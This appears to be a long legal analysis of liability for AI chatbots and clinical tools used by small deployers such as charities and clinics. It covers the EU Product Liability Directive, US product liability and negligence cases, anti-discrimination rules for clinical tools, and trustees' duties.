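The directive makes several kinds of company liable. The table applies its main categories to the small deployers in the earlier examples.

| Party | When it is liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, even if a component it chose caused the defect | The platform |
| Component manufacturer | Its component is defective and makes the whole product defective | The model developer |
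| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European reseller of an American chatbot builder |
| Distributor | The injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or the distributor that supplied it, within a month of her request | Possibly the charity |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the product | It makes the change outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies the product or puts it into service | The clinic that turned a general chatbot into a triage tool |

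The definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services, so it should cover a model that the platform uses over the internet. If the model is defective, the injured tenant can recover full compensation from either the platform or the model developer, and the two companies can then dispute their shares. The model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the platform's design or from instructions the platform gave it. A system prompt that pushed the model towards short, confident answers might count as such an instruction.

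A small deployer that only uses a tool is normally not liable under product liability rules. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser can be liable for mistakes in the letters under other rules, but hasn't put a product on the market. A clinic that uses an AI scribe is in the same position.

The charity is more exposed to liability because it gives its clients the chatbot itself to use. A distributor is anyone, other than the manufacturer or importer, who supplies a product for use in the course of a commercial activity, and a free supply can still count as commercial. The recitals mention products made for publicly funded services, so a charity with a council contract can't safely assume it falls outside this definition.

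If the charity is a distributor and its platform has an office in Ireland, it can avoid liability by answering the tenant's letter within a month, which any organisation that keeps its invoices can do. But if it bought the chatbot directly from an American start-up with no importer or representative in the EU, it has no European company to name and no distributor that supplied it. On a literal reading, the charity would then be liable for the injury, and it might even count as the importer. Before signing up, the office manager should therefore check that the supplier has an establishment or an authorised representative in the EU, and needs no technical skill to do so.

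### How a deployer becomes a manufacturer

Under the directive, a deployer counts as an AI tool's manufacturer if it presents itself as one by adding its name, trademark or other distinguishing feature to the tool. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for the agent's defects even if it isn't at fault, and can't use a contract term to avoid paying the victim.

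Under the EU AI Act, rebranding turns a deployer into a provider only if the system is high-risk. The directive's rebranding rule has no such limit, so it can apply to an ordinary housing chatbot. Many chatbot builders encourage customers to choose a name, a logo and a colour scheme. If the charity calls its chatbot "Ask Our Advisers" and never names the platform, a visitor could easily think that the charity made it. Naming the platform under the chat window would weaken that impression, but no court has yet decided how much branding triggers the rule.

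An organisation is also a manufacturer if it has a product designed for it or develops one for its own use. A charity that pays a freelancer to build an advice app is an example of the first case. The second case matters more now that people who can't program can get a working app by describing it to an AI coding tool. Januschewsky is right that tools a business builds only for itself never reach the market, but the directive also covers putting a product into service, which means its first commercial use when nobody has marketed it before. A clinic that builds its own dosage calculator and uses it on patients is therefore probably a manufacturer.

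The other route is *substantial modification*. If product safety rules define the term for a type of product, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also either creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Uploading leaflets to a chatbot builder should not count, because the platform's provider invites customers to do this and so authorises the change.

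The clinic's triage instruction is much more likely to count as a substantial modification. It gave a writing and search tool a medical purpose and added the risk that a patient having a heart attack would wait at home. If that makes the clinic the manufacturer, it must compensate patients for such injuries under the directive, even if it wasn't at fault. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its change didn't affect. That would be hard, because the clinic would have to separate the model's errors in assessing symptoms from its own instruction to assess them.

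The chatbot's supplier may still be liable. Under the AI Act, one sentence excluding high-risk uses can end the supplier's duty to help the clinic. But in product liability, courts also consider foreseeable use, including misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and under the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A supplier that knows clinics use its chatbot for triage would therefore have trouble relying on that exclusion. It would have a better defence if the clinic had ignored a clear refusal by the software itself.

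### Updates after the sale

Traditionally, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. That defence would have helped software companies, because they keep changing their products after customers start using them. The directive removes it when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has that control if it can still send updates.

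Suppose the barbecue advice first appeared after the model developer replaced its model last week. The platform can't defend itself by saying that the chatbot was safe when the charity subscribed in March, because the platform chose a product whose central component another company updates, and it authorised the supply of those updates. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is likewise responsible if it designs a learning system that can develop unexpected behaviour.

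A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and it is widely known that language models sometimes give false or dangerous answers. Member states may also restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

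Only fault by the injured person, or by someone she is responsible for, can reduce the compensation a manufacturer owes her. If the chatbot is defective and the charity ignored two complaints about it, the platform must still compensate the tenant in full. The platform may then try to recover part of the money from the charity under national law, but that claim depends on the charity's own carelessness.

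Updates can also change which law applies to a product. The 1985 law continues to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, which includes most chatbots in use today. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new from the time of the modification, and an update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a modification. So a chatbot from 2025 may move from the old rules to the new ones without the charity noticing. Whether replacing one language model with another counts as a substantial modification will depend on how it changes the product and its risks.

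### Proving that the chatbot was defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, presentation and foreseeable use, the products people can be expected to use it with, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A chatbot for tenants in distress could therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that recommends films.

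It is less clear whether a single bad answer makes a chatbot defective. If it gives sound advice 9,999 times and dangerous advice once, a court could call the product unsafe because of that one answer, or consider the error rate and decide that the public can't expect perfection. A dangerous answer is stronger evidence of a defect if the platform could have blocked it with a simple filter, or if other customers have received it too.

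The tenant couldn't measure an error rate, but the directive gives her some help. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The recitals extend this to documents the company has to compile specially. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets.

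A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the tenant has established the defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the technology is so complicated that she would face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, she only has to show that the one she can't prove is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such technology, and say she needn't explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

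These rules would help the tenant far more than a right to inspect the model's code, which she couldn't read. But they can't restore logs that the platform has already deleted. Under the recitals, a high-risk system without legally required logging is in breach, which leads to a presumption that it is defective, but the AI Act doesn't require logs for a housing chatbot. The charity can easily help by saving the transcript as soon as a client complains.

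Business groups object to how easily claimants might be able to use the presumptions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to issue guidance on them. Participants at a meeting in Brussels in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of litigation. Their concern about consistency is reasonable. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so the same claim might succeed in Finland and fail in Germany.

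### What damage counts

Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid someone's losses may take over that person's claim, and a body such as a consumer organisation may act on behalf of several people where national law allows it. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to any data used for work. A charity that loses its client database because of a faulty AI tool therefore has to rely on its contract.

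Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals describe this as damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment, so being upset by a rude answer isn't enough. Januschewsky adds that the new law abolishes the €500 that claimants previously had to bear themselves for property damage.

Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or damaged property, isn't enough for a claim under the directive. Neither is discrimination or a breach of privacy. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned its customers in October 2026 that they would bear any losses themselves if they gave their login details to an AI agent. Even a serious defect in the agent wouldn't entitle them to claim the missing money under the directive.

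The table compares the barbecue advice with the wrong eviction deadline, and adds a version in which the eviction makes the tenant ill. The amounts are invented, and the charity is in Ireland.

| | Dangerous heating advice | Missed eviction deadline | Missed deadline, then illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The tenant gets carbon monoxide poisoning | She loses her home and €30,000 in legal costs, moving costs and higher rent | She loses the same €30,000, and a doctor diagnoses severe depression |
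| What the directive covers | Medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering if national law allows it | Nothing | Treatment and the earnings she loses through illness, but not the €30,000 |
| Main obstacle | Whether the answer is information or the work of a product | The type of loss | Proving that the chatbot's mistake led to the illness |
| Who pays under the directive | The platform, and the model developer if its model was defective | Nobody | The same companies, if she can prove the link |

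The charity is not liable under the directive in any of these cases, unless it has become a manufacturer or the rule on distributors applies to it. In the deadline case, though, the companies that made the chatbot are not liable under the directive either. The tenant would have to claim under contract law or for negligence, and the charity is the organisation she knows to claim against.

The directive's value to small deployers therefore depends on their work. It covers most of the serious harm that AI could cause in a clinic, where mistakes injure people. It covers little of the harm at organisations that advise on debt, benefits, immigration or housing, where mistakes mainly cost people money or legal rights. The limit has some justification, because physical injuries are finite and fairly easy to verify, while a single wrong figure in widely used software could cause financial losses of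 almost any size. Still, it allows a tenant to claim for a laptop destroyed by a faulty update but not for becoming homeless, which is a greater harm.

### Waiving claims against small software makers

A manufacturer that has paid a victim can normally seek reimbursement from the maker of a defective component. The directive lets the two companies agree to waive this right if the component is software and its maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Such an enterprise broadly has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The victim can still claim in full from either company.

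According to the recitals, the rule is meant to support innovation by small software makers. Without it, one bug could bankrupt a three-person company that sells a date-recognition tool to a large platform. The platform can check the tool before using it, and it agrees to take on the risk, presumably in return for a lower price.

The exception doesn't help small deployers. A charity that only uses a chatbot isn't liable as a manufacturer, so it doesn't need protection from recourse, and it doesn't make software components that anyone else integrates. The exception may even harm a charity that has become a manufacturer by building a small company's chatbot into its own branded app. If the small company's standard terms contain a waiver, the charity could have to compensate the poisoned tenant and recover nothing from the company. The rule is based on the assumption that the company higher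 up the supply chain is the weaker party, which is often wrong when the customer is a charity.

### How many countries are ready

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps but not published a draft, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. That makes at least four of the 27 member states, and perhaps a few more, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were also well advanced.

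Other countries will miss the deadline for implementing the directive. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same deadline, although it isn't in the EU.

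Ireland, where the housing charity is based, was among the seven countries without a published draft. A directive can't by itself impose obligations on a private company, so if the Irish law is late, a tenant would have to use the existing product liability law, which Irish courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but few people with a housing problem will want to bring a second lawsuit.

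National differences will remain after every country has acted. Denmark, for instance, proposes to keep its own rule for distributors. Once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, a Danish distributor must prove that it didn't make the product dangerous. A charity without technical staff that counts as a distributor could find that very difficult.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

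The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Because it built on national fault rules, it could have helped people claim for financial loss and discrimination wherever national law compensates them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

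Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable for. She wants a new act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, countered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which haven't yet taken effect.

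The Commission also considers the existing law sufficient. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview published a few days before the debate, Jahangir (2026) says that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, repeatedly defended the AI Act as adequate for the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, replies that several members of parliament see gaps. One of them is Axel Voss, who belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly.

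Van Sparrentak's comparison with a bad charger isn't a good argument for another law, because the new Product Liability Directive already covers AI products that injure people in that way. A better argument is that the directive leaves out other harm, such as the tenant's €30,000 loss, or damage from a model that its developer is still testing and hasn't put on the market. Kokalari's reply doesn't answer that argument, because the AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't compensate anyone. The Act also imposes very few duties on an ordinary advice chatbot.

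Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would have both benefits and drawbacks for small deployers. Its rules on evidence would make it easier to prove fault, but the party at fault could be the charity. A revision that gave claimants better access to the platform's and model developer's records would help the tenant without making the charity the easiest party to sue.

### Is an AI service a product in the United States?

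American product liability is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines products as tangible goods, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts have long refused to apply strict liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product, but accepted that aeronautical charts could be, because pilots use them more like a compass than a book.

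The best-known decision about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

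In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), however, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that estimated whether defendants were safe to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and recommendations. Triage and tenant-screening scores seem to be a similar kind of output.

Under the distinction in *Garcia*, it is uncertain whether the poisoned tenant would win in an American court. The platform would describe the defect as a bad sentence, which sounds like expression, so her lawyers would be wise to concentrate on the missing safety filter, which sounds like design. The tenant who missed her deadline would probably lose, because American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

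American law can be harsher on intermediaries than the EU directive. In many states, strict liability covers every commercial seller in the chain, including a shop that could not have discovered the defect, although other states protect innocent sellers. A charity that gives free advice is normally not in the business of selling products, and courts usually treat hospitals and doctors as providing a service rather than selling a product. A small deployer is more exposed if it charges people for access to an AI tool.

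### Component makers and model developers

Under the component-parts rule in the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective. It isn't liable merely because someone else put a sound component to a bad use.

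A developer that sells access to a general model and has never heard of the charity's platform could therefore argue that its model is a sound component. That argument is reasonable if the platform turned off the model's safety filters. It is less convincing if the model recommends indoor barbecues with its standard settings, because then the model itself may be defective. The developer's position is also weaker if it worked closely with the platform. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim against Google proceed on the allegation that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

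The rule is sensible where the platform has engineers who can test the component. But it can leave a gap in liability when two components that work separately fail together, as in the earlier example of the ambiguous leaflet. The platform should pay in that case, since it designed the combination.

### Warnings that the doctor cannot use

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs and medical devices, most American states apply the *learned-intermediary rule*, under which the manufacturer meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. This works well for drugs. For example, a doctor who understands a warning about bleeding and knows that the patient takes blood thinners can prescribe something else.

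The rule could apply to AI software that a doctor uses as a prescription device. Consider a practice with two doctors that uses a tool to find fractures in X-rays. If the manual says "Do not use for children under five", the doctors can follow the instruction, and the manufacturer has warned them adequately. But they can't act on a warning that "Accuracy may vary in populations that differ from the training data", because they don't know how their patients compare with the training data and have too few cases to find out. A patient could do even less with that warning.

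The Restatement allows a manufacturer to rely on health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk by following its warning. If the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that they won't be, it must warn the patient directly. Courts developed this exception in cases about mass vaccination, where patients queued for an injection and no doctor considered their individual risks. A small practice that receives an unusable statistical warning is in a comparable position, because the doctor is present but can't provide the protection that justifies the manufacturer's reliance.

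Admittedly, doctors are professionals who choose their tools, and they routinely prescribe drugs whose chemistry they couldn't explain. But a drug's label translates the chemistry into instructions about doses and patients. A supplier of AI can do the same by testing its tool on different groups and stating where it shouldn't be used. The rule should therefore protect only suppliers that give warnings a doctor can act on. It concerns only the duty to warn, so a patient can still claim that the software's design was defective.

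Outside medicine, some states have a similar rule for *sophisticated intermediaries*. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's highest court held that a supplier can rely on its customer to warn people further down the chain if the customer has received adequate warnings, or already knows or should know of the danger. In either case, the supplier's reliance must be reasonable. A platform would struggle to argue that a housing charity with nine employees is sophisticated about language models.

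### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

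This division is close to the EU's, but two differences matter to the charity. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the tenant who missed her deadline might have a claim against the companies that made the chatbot. A deployer's misuse also has to be intentional, so an office manager who misunderstood the manual would be safer than one who ignored a clear prohibition. The clinic that set up its own triage system would probably still be liable.

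According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would put the burden on the developer rather than the deployer. But "actions against third parties" describes an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than a chatbot that gives a client bad advice.

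Some proposals would also hold the deployer liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want to make the companies that build advanced AI models, and those who use them, civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. It might do so for a company that runs thousands of agents and can monitor them, but a charity using an agent inside its email software could do little to prevent an attack except switch the agent off.

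## Duties an organisation keeps when it buys in AI

The tenant who lost €30,000 because of a wrong eviction deadline may be able to sue the charity for negligence, though she can't claim that money under the EU's product liability rules. Buying the chatbot from another company isn't in itself a defence. Her claim depends on what duty the charity owed her and how carefully it acted.

### Negligence and free advice

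To win a negligence claim, the tenant must prove that the charity owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, and that the breach caused her a kind of loss the law compensates.

Courts in England and Ireland are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, but they make an exception for careless advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords held that people who give information, even for free, can owe a duty of care if they take responsibility for it and someone reasonably relies on it. A charity that invites tenants to put their questions to a chatbot called "Ask Our Advisers" has probably taken on that responsibility. A clear disclaimer could defeat the claim, as it did for the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, but the charity would then be telling tenants not to rely on a service it set up for them.

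Causation may be harder to prove. If the tenant had no defence to the eviction claim, she would have lost her home even if she had met the deadline. If she had a real chance of winning, a court may award her part of the loss.

### The airline chatbot case

The best-known decision about an organisation's chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied in time and got no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

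Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

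The decision supports the tenant less than it seems to. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer, and the charity sells nothing to the tenant. He also didn't discuss who had built the chatbot or whether anyone had tested it, and Air Canada supplied no information about how it worked. In a note to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A charity that produced up-to-date leaflets and a record of its spot checks would have a better defence than the airline, which offered no evidence of care.

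California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. AB 316, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, the bill's author presents it as a simple guardrail and mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

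Under AB 316, a claimant suing a small deployer over what its chatbot said still has to prove her case. She would usually rely on the general rule, cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that people are responsible for harm caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A Californian charity could argue that it couldn't have foreseen the error, or that the platform was mostly to blame. But blaming the platform may not save the charity much money, because California applies joint and several liability to financial losses such as medical bills. A charity that was 10% at fault could owe all of those losses if the platform were bankrupt.

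### The standard for a small or volunteer body

Courts generally set the standard of care by the activity, rather than by the ability of the person doing it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified driver. A volunteer who advises tenants likewise can't excuse giving a tenant the wrong deadline by saying she is new or unpaid.

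But the activity also limits what a court can expect. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears. The judge held that the jeweller had to be as careful as a competent jeweller, not as a surgeon. By the same reasoning, a court would compare the charity with other housing advice services rather than with software companies. Its staff should know the 14-day deadline, but they don't have to know how the platform's search software chooses passages from a leaflet.

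Some laws make allowances for voluntary work. Since 2011, unpaid volunteers in Ireland have not been personally liable for ordinary negligence. Their organisation can still be liable, although a court must consider how useful the organisation's work is to society when deciding whether it owed a duty of care. This may help the organisation in a borderline case, but it doesn't lower the standard of care once the court has found a duty.

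A small budget matters more when the court decides which precautions were reasonable. In the earlier example with invented prices, a deadline test cost a single charity far more than the harm it prevented, so a court would be unlikely to call the charity careless for not buying it. But the charity could have taken a much cheaper precaution by not letting the chatbot answer questions about court deadlines and giving callers a telephone number instead.

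Deciding to use an untested tool for that purpose can therefore be the breach. The tenant wouldn't need to find out which had failed, the leaflet, the search software or the model. She could argue that no reasonable advice service would let a chatbot answer such questions at night without testing it on them or asking whether the supplier had.

A small organisation that relies on outside experts can be liable for choosing them carelessly. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), the English Court of Appeal held a club liable after an explosion injured a volunteer who was helping the two-man team it had hired for a fireworks display. The club hadn't taken reasonable care to choose competent contractors and, among other things, hadn't checked whether they had insurance. It could have asked about insurance without understanding explosives, and a charity can similarly ask an AI provider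 what it has tested, which uses it advises against and whether it is insured. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knows that fireworks are dangerous, while an office manager may see a chatbot as a search box. But not knowing the risk is becoming a less convincing excuse as warnings about AI errors become common knowledge.

### Clinicians who follow or ignore AI

A clinician owes her patients a duty of care whether or not she uses AI. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and whether that practice has a logical basis. Most American states also compare her with competent colleagues. Her liability depends on whether the AI recommends ordinary treatment and whether she follows that recommendation. The table assumes that the patient suffers harm and that the clinician's choice caused it.

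| Situation | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The AI wrongly recommends ordinary treatment, and she follows it | Usually not negligent, unless something in the patient's history or symptoms should have warned her |
| The AI correctly recommends ordinary treatment, and she ignores it | Probably negligent, unless she had a good clinical reason |
| The AI wrongly recommends unusual treatment, and she follows it | Probably negligent, because competent colleagues wouldn't have done it without further evidence |
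| The AI correctly recommends unusual treatment, and she ignores it | Usually not negligent, because she gave the treatment that colleagues would have given |

These rules favour using AI to confirm ordinary treatment over using it to find something better. This protects patients from bad recommendations but can discourage doctors from acting on good ones. This will change as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not fitting their boats with working radios, even though few other owners had them. Courts defer more to custom in medicine, but a clinic may eventually have to defend refusing a proven, cheap tool.

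Inexperience doesn't lower the standard of care a clinician must meet, but asking for help can satisfy it. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a senior colleague to check, but the colleague missed the mistake. The English Court of Appeal held in 1986 that the junior doctor wasn't negligent, because he had asked for help. A doctor at a large hospital who doubts an AI recommendation may be able to ask a specialist team, whereas one in a two-person practice can ask her partner about the patient but has nobody to ask about the software.

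The clinic normally has to pay for its employees' negligence. Neither the clinic nor the clinician can transfer the patient's claim to the software company by pointing out that the tool was wrong. Whether the clinic can later recover the money from the company depends mainly on their contract.

### Discrimination through clinical tools

A regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also requires American health care organisations that receive federal money to prevent discrimination by the tools they use. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), these include any provider that receives Medicare payments, so the regulation covers many small practices.

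A US federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR), prohibits clinics from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through a "patient care decision support tool". Clinics have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these traits as inputs, and they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. They have had to comply with these last two duties since 1 May 2025.

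The rule also covers tools that don't use AI. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas and calculators among them. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that software for scheduling, medical coding or staffing falls outside the definition because it is unrelated to clinical decisions.

"Reasonable efforts" is a sensible standard for an organisation that can't inspect its tools. Manatt reports that the health department added the two duties after commenters said it was difficult to tell whether a tool had discriminatory features. The department also acknowledged that clinics may not know which datasets a developer used (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*). It enforces the rule case by case, considering each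 organisation's resources and the complexity of its tools (Privacy + Security Academy, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools Including AI*, 2024).

Suppose a two-doctor practice uses an old kidney function formula that adjusts for race. The doctors can see the adjustment in the published formula and switch to a version without it, as American kidney specialists have recommended since 2021. The practice has made a reasonable effort at almost no cost. But if the practice's records system produces a sepsis warning from 80 undisclosed inputs, the doctors can only ask the supplier whether race is one of them and keep a copy of the answer.

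The supplier will soon have less reason to answer a clinic's questions. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified records software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include the tool's intended patients, its known risks, how well it performed in testing, and whether it uses traits such as race or sex as inputs, which a clinic needs to know under section 92.210. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

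In October 2026 the health department removed the requirement as part of a wider cut in software rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion from the whole package. The new rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), puts most of the changes into effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027. The clinic's duty to identify risky inputs hasn't changed, and McDermott emphasises that a clinic must comply regardless of what the developer is liable for. A small clinic could reasonably say that it asked and got no reply, but that wouldn't help a patient whom the tool had failed.

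Section 92.210 has survived recent changes to civil rights law, though enforcement may be weaker. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions in the same regulations, as the health department announced (HHS, 2026). The list of those provisions in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't include section 92.210.

In July 2026, HHS ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Under disparate-impact liability, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to. The change matters for AI because most bias in software is unintended. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so protection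 from unintended disability discrimination, for example, remains.

The Section 1557 regulations refer to the Title VI rules, so a patient may now find it harder to get HHS to act on an unintended racial disparity. The regulations still contain the duty to make reasonable efforts, which doesn't depend on proof that anyone intended to discriminate.

Another part of the regulations gives clinics a much more definite duty. If a clinic uses machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the translation. A small clinic can comply without knowing anything about the translation model, although it has to pay the translator.

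### Trustees' duties

Trustees keep their legal responsibilities when a charity buys AI. In England and Wales, they share equal responsibility for the charity, according to the Charity Commission's *The essential trustee*. The regulator expects volunteers to do their best to comply with their duties, but doesn't expect them to be perfect. English law generally demands more of a trustee who has relevant expertise, so a retired software engineer on the board might have to ask questions that wouldn't occur to the others.

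The Charity Commission's *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies these duties to AI. Trustees must not delegate their decisions to AI. They may be in breach of their duties if they make a critical decision based only on AI-generated advice, without reasonable independent checks. The Commission also expects charities to have human oversight that prevents material errors, and to understand how securely each tool handles data.

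The Commission wrote this in April 2024, when it considered AI incapable of giving accurate legal advice. Models have improved greatly since then, but the duty not to delegate doesn't depend on how good they are. Trustees who followed an excellent solicitor's advice without reading it would have the same problem. The expectation of oversight is harder to meet when a chatbot answers at night, so limiting the subjects it covers is a more realistic way for trustees to comply.

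According to the Fundraising Regulator, a charity is accountable for AI-generated material it uses to raise money, including material from an outside fundraising company. Withers' *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising* (2026) adds that trustees must oversee this use and that the charity should do a proportionate risk assessment before it starts using AI. This duty is manageable because someone at the charity can read an appeal letter before it goes out.

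Trustees mostly owe these duties to the charity rather than to its clients, so the tenant would normally sue the organisation. But many small charities and congregations are unincorporated, which means the law doesn't treat them as separate from the people who run them. Their trustees may have to pay a claim personally if the charity's funds run out.

### When nobody pays

The United States sometimes protects charities at the expense of the people they harm. In the 19th century, American courts began giving charities immunity from negligence claims, so that donors' money would go to the cause. A federal appeals court rejected this immunity in 1942, when Judge Wiley Rutledge wrote of charity that "in the common law it cannot be careless". Most states then abandoned full immunity.

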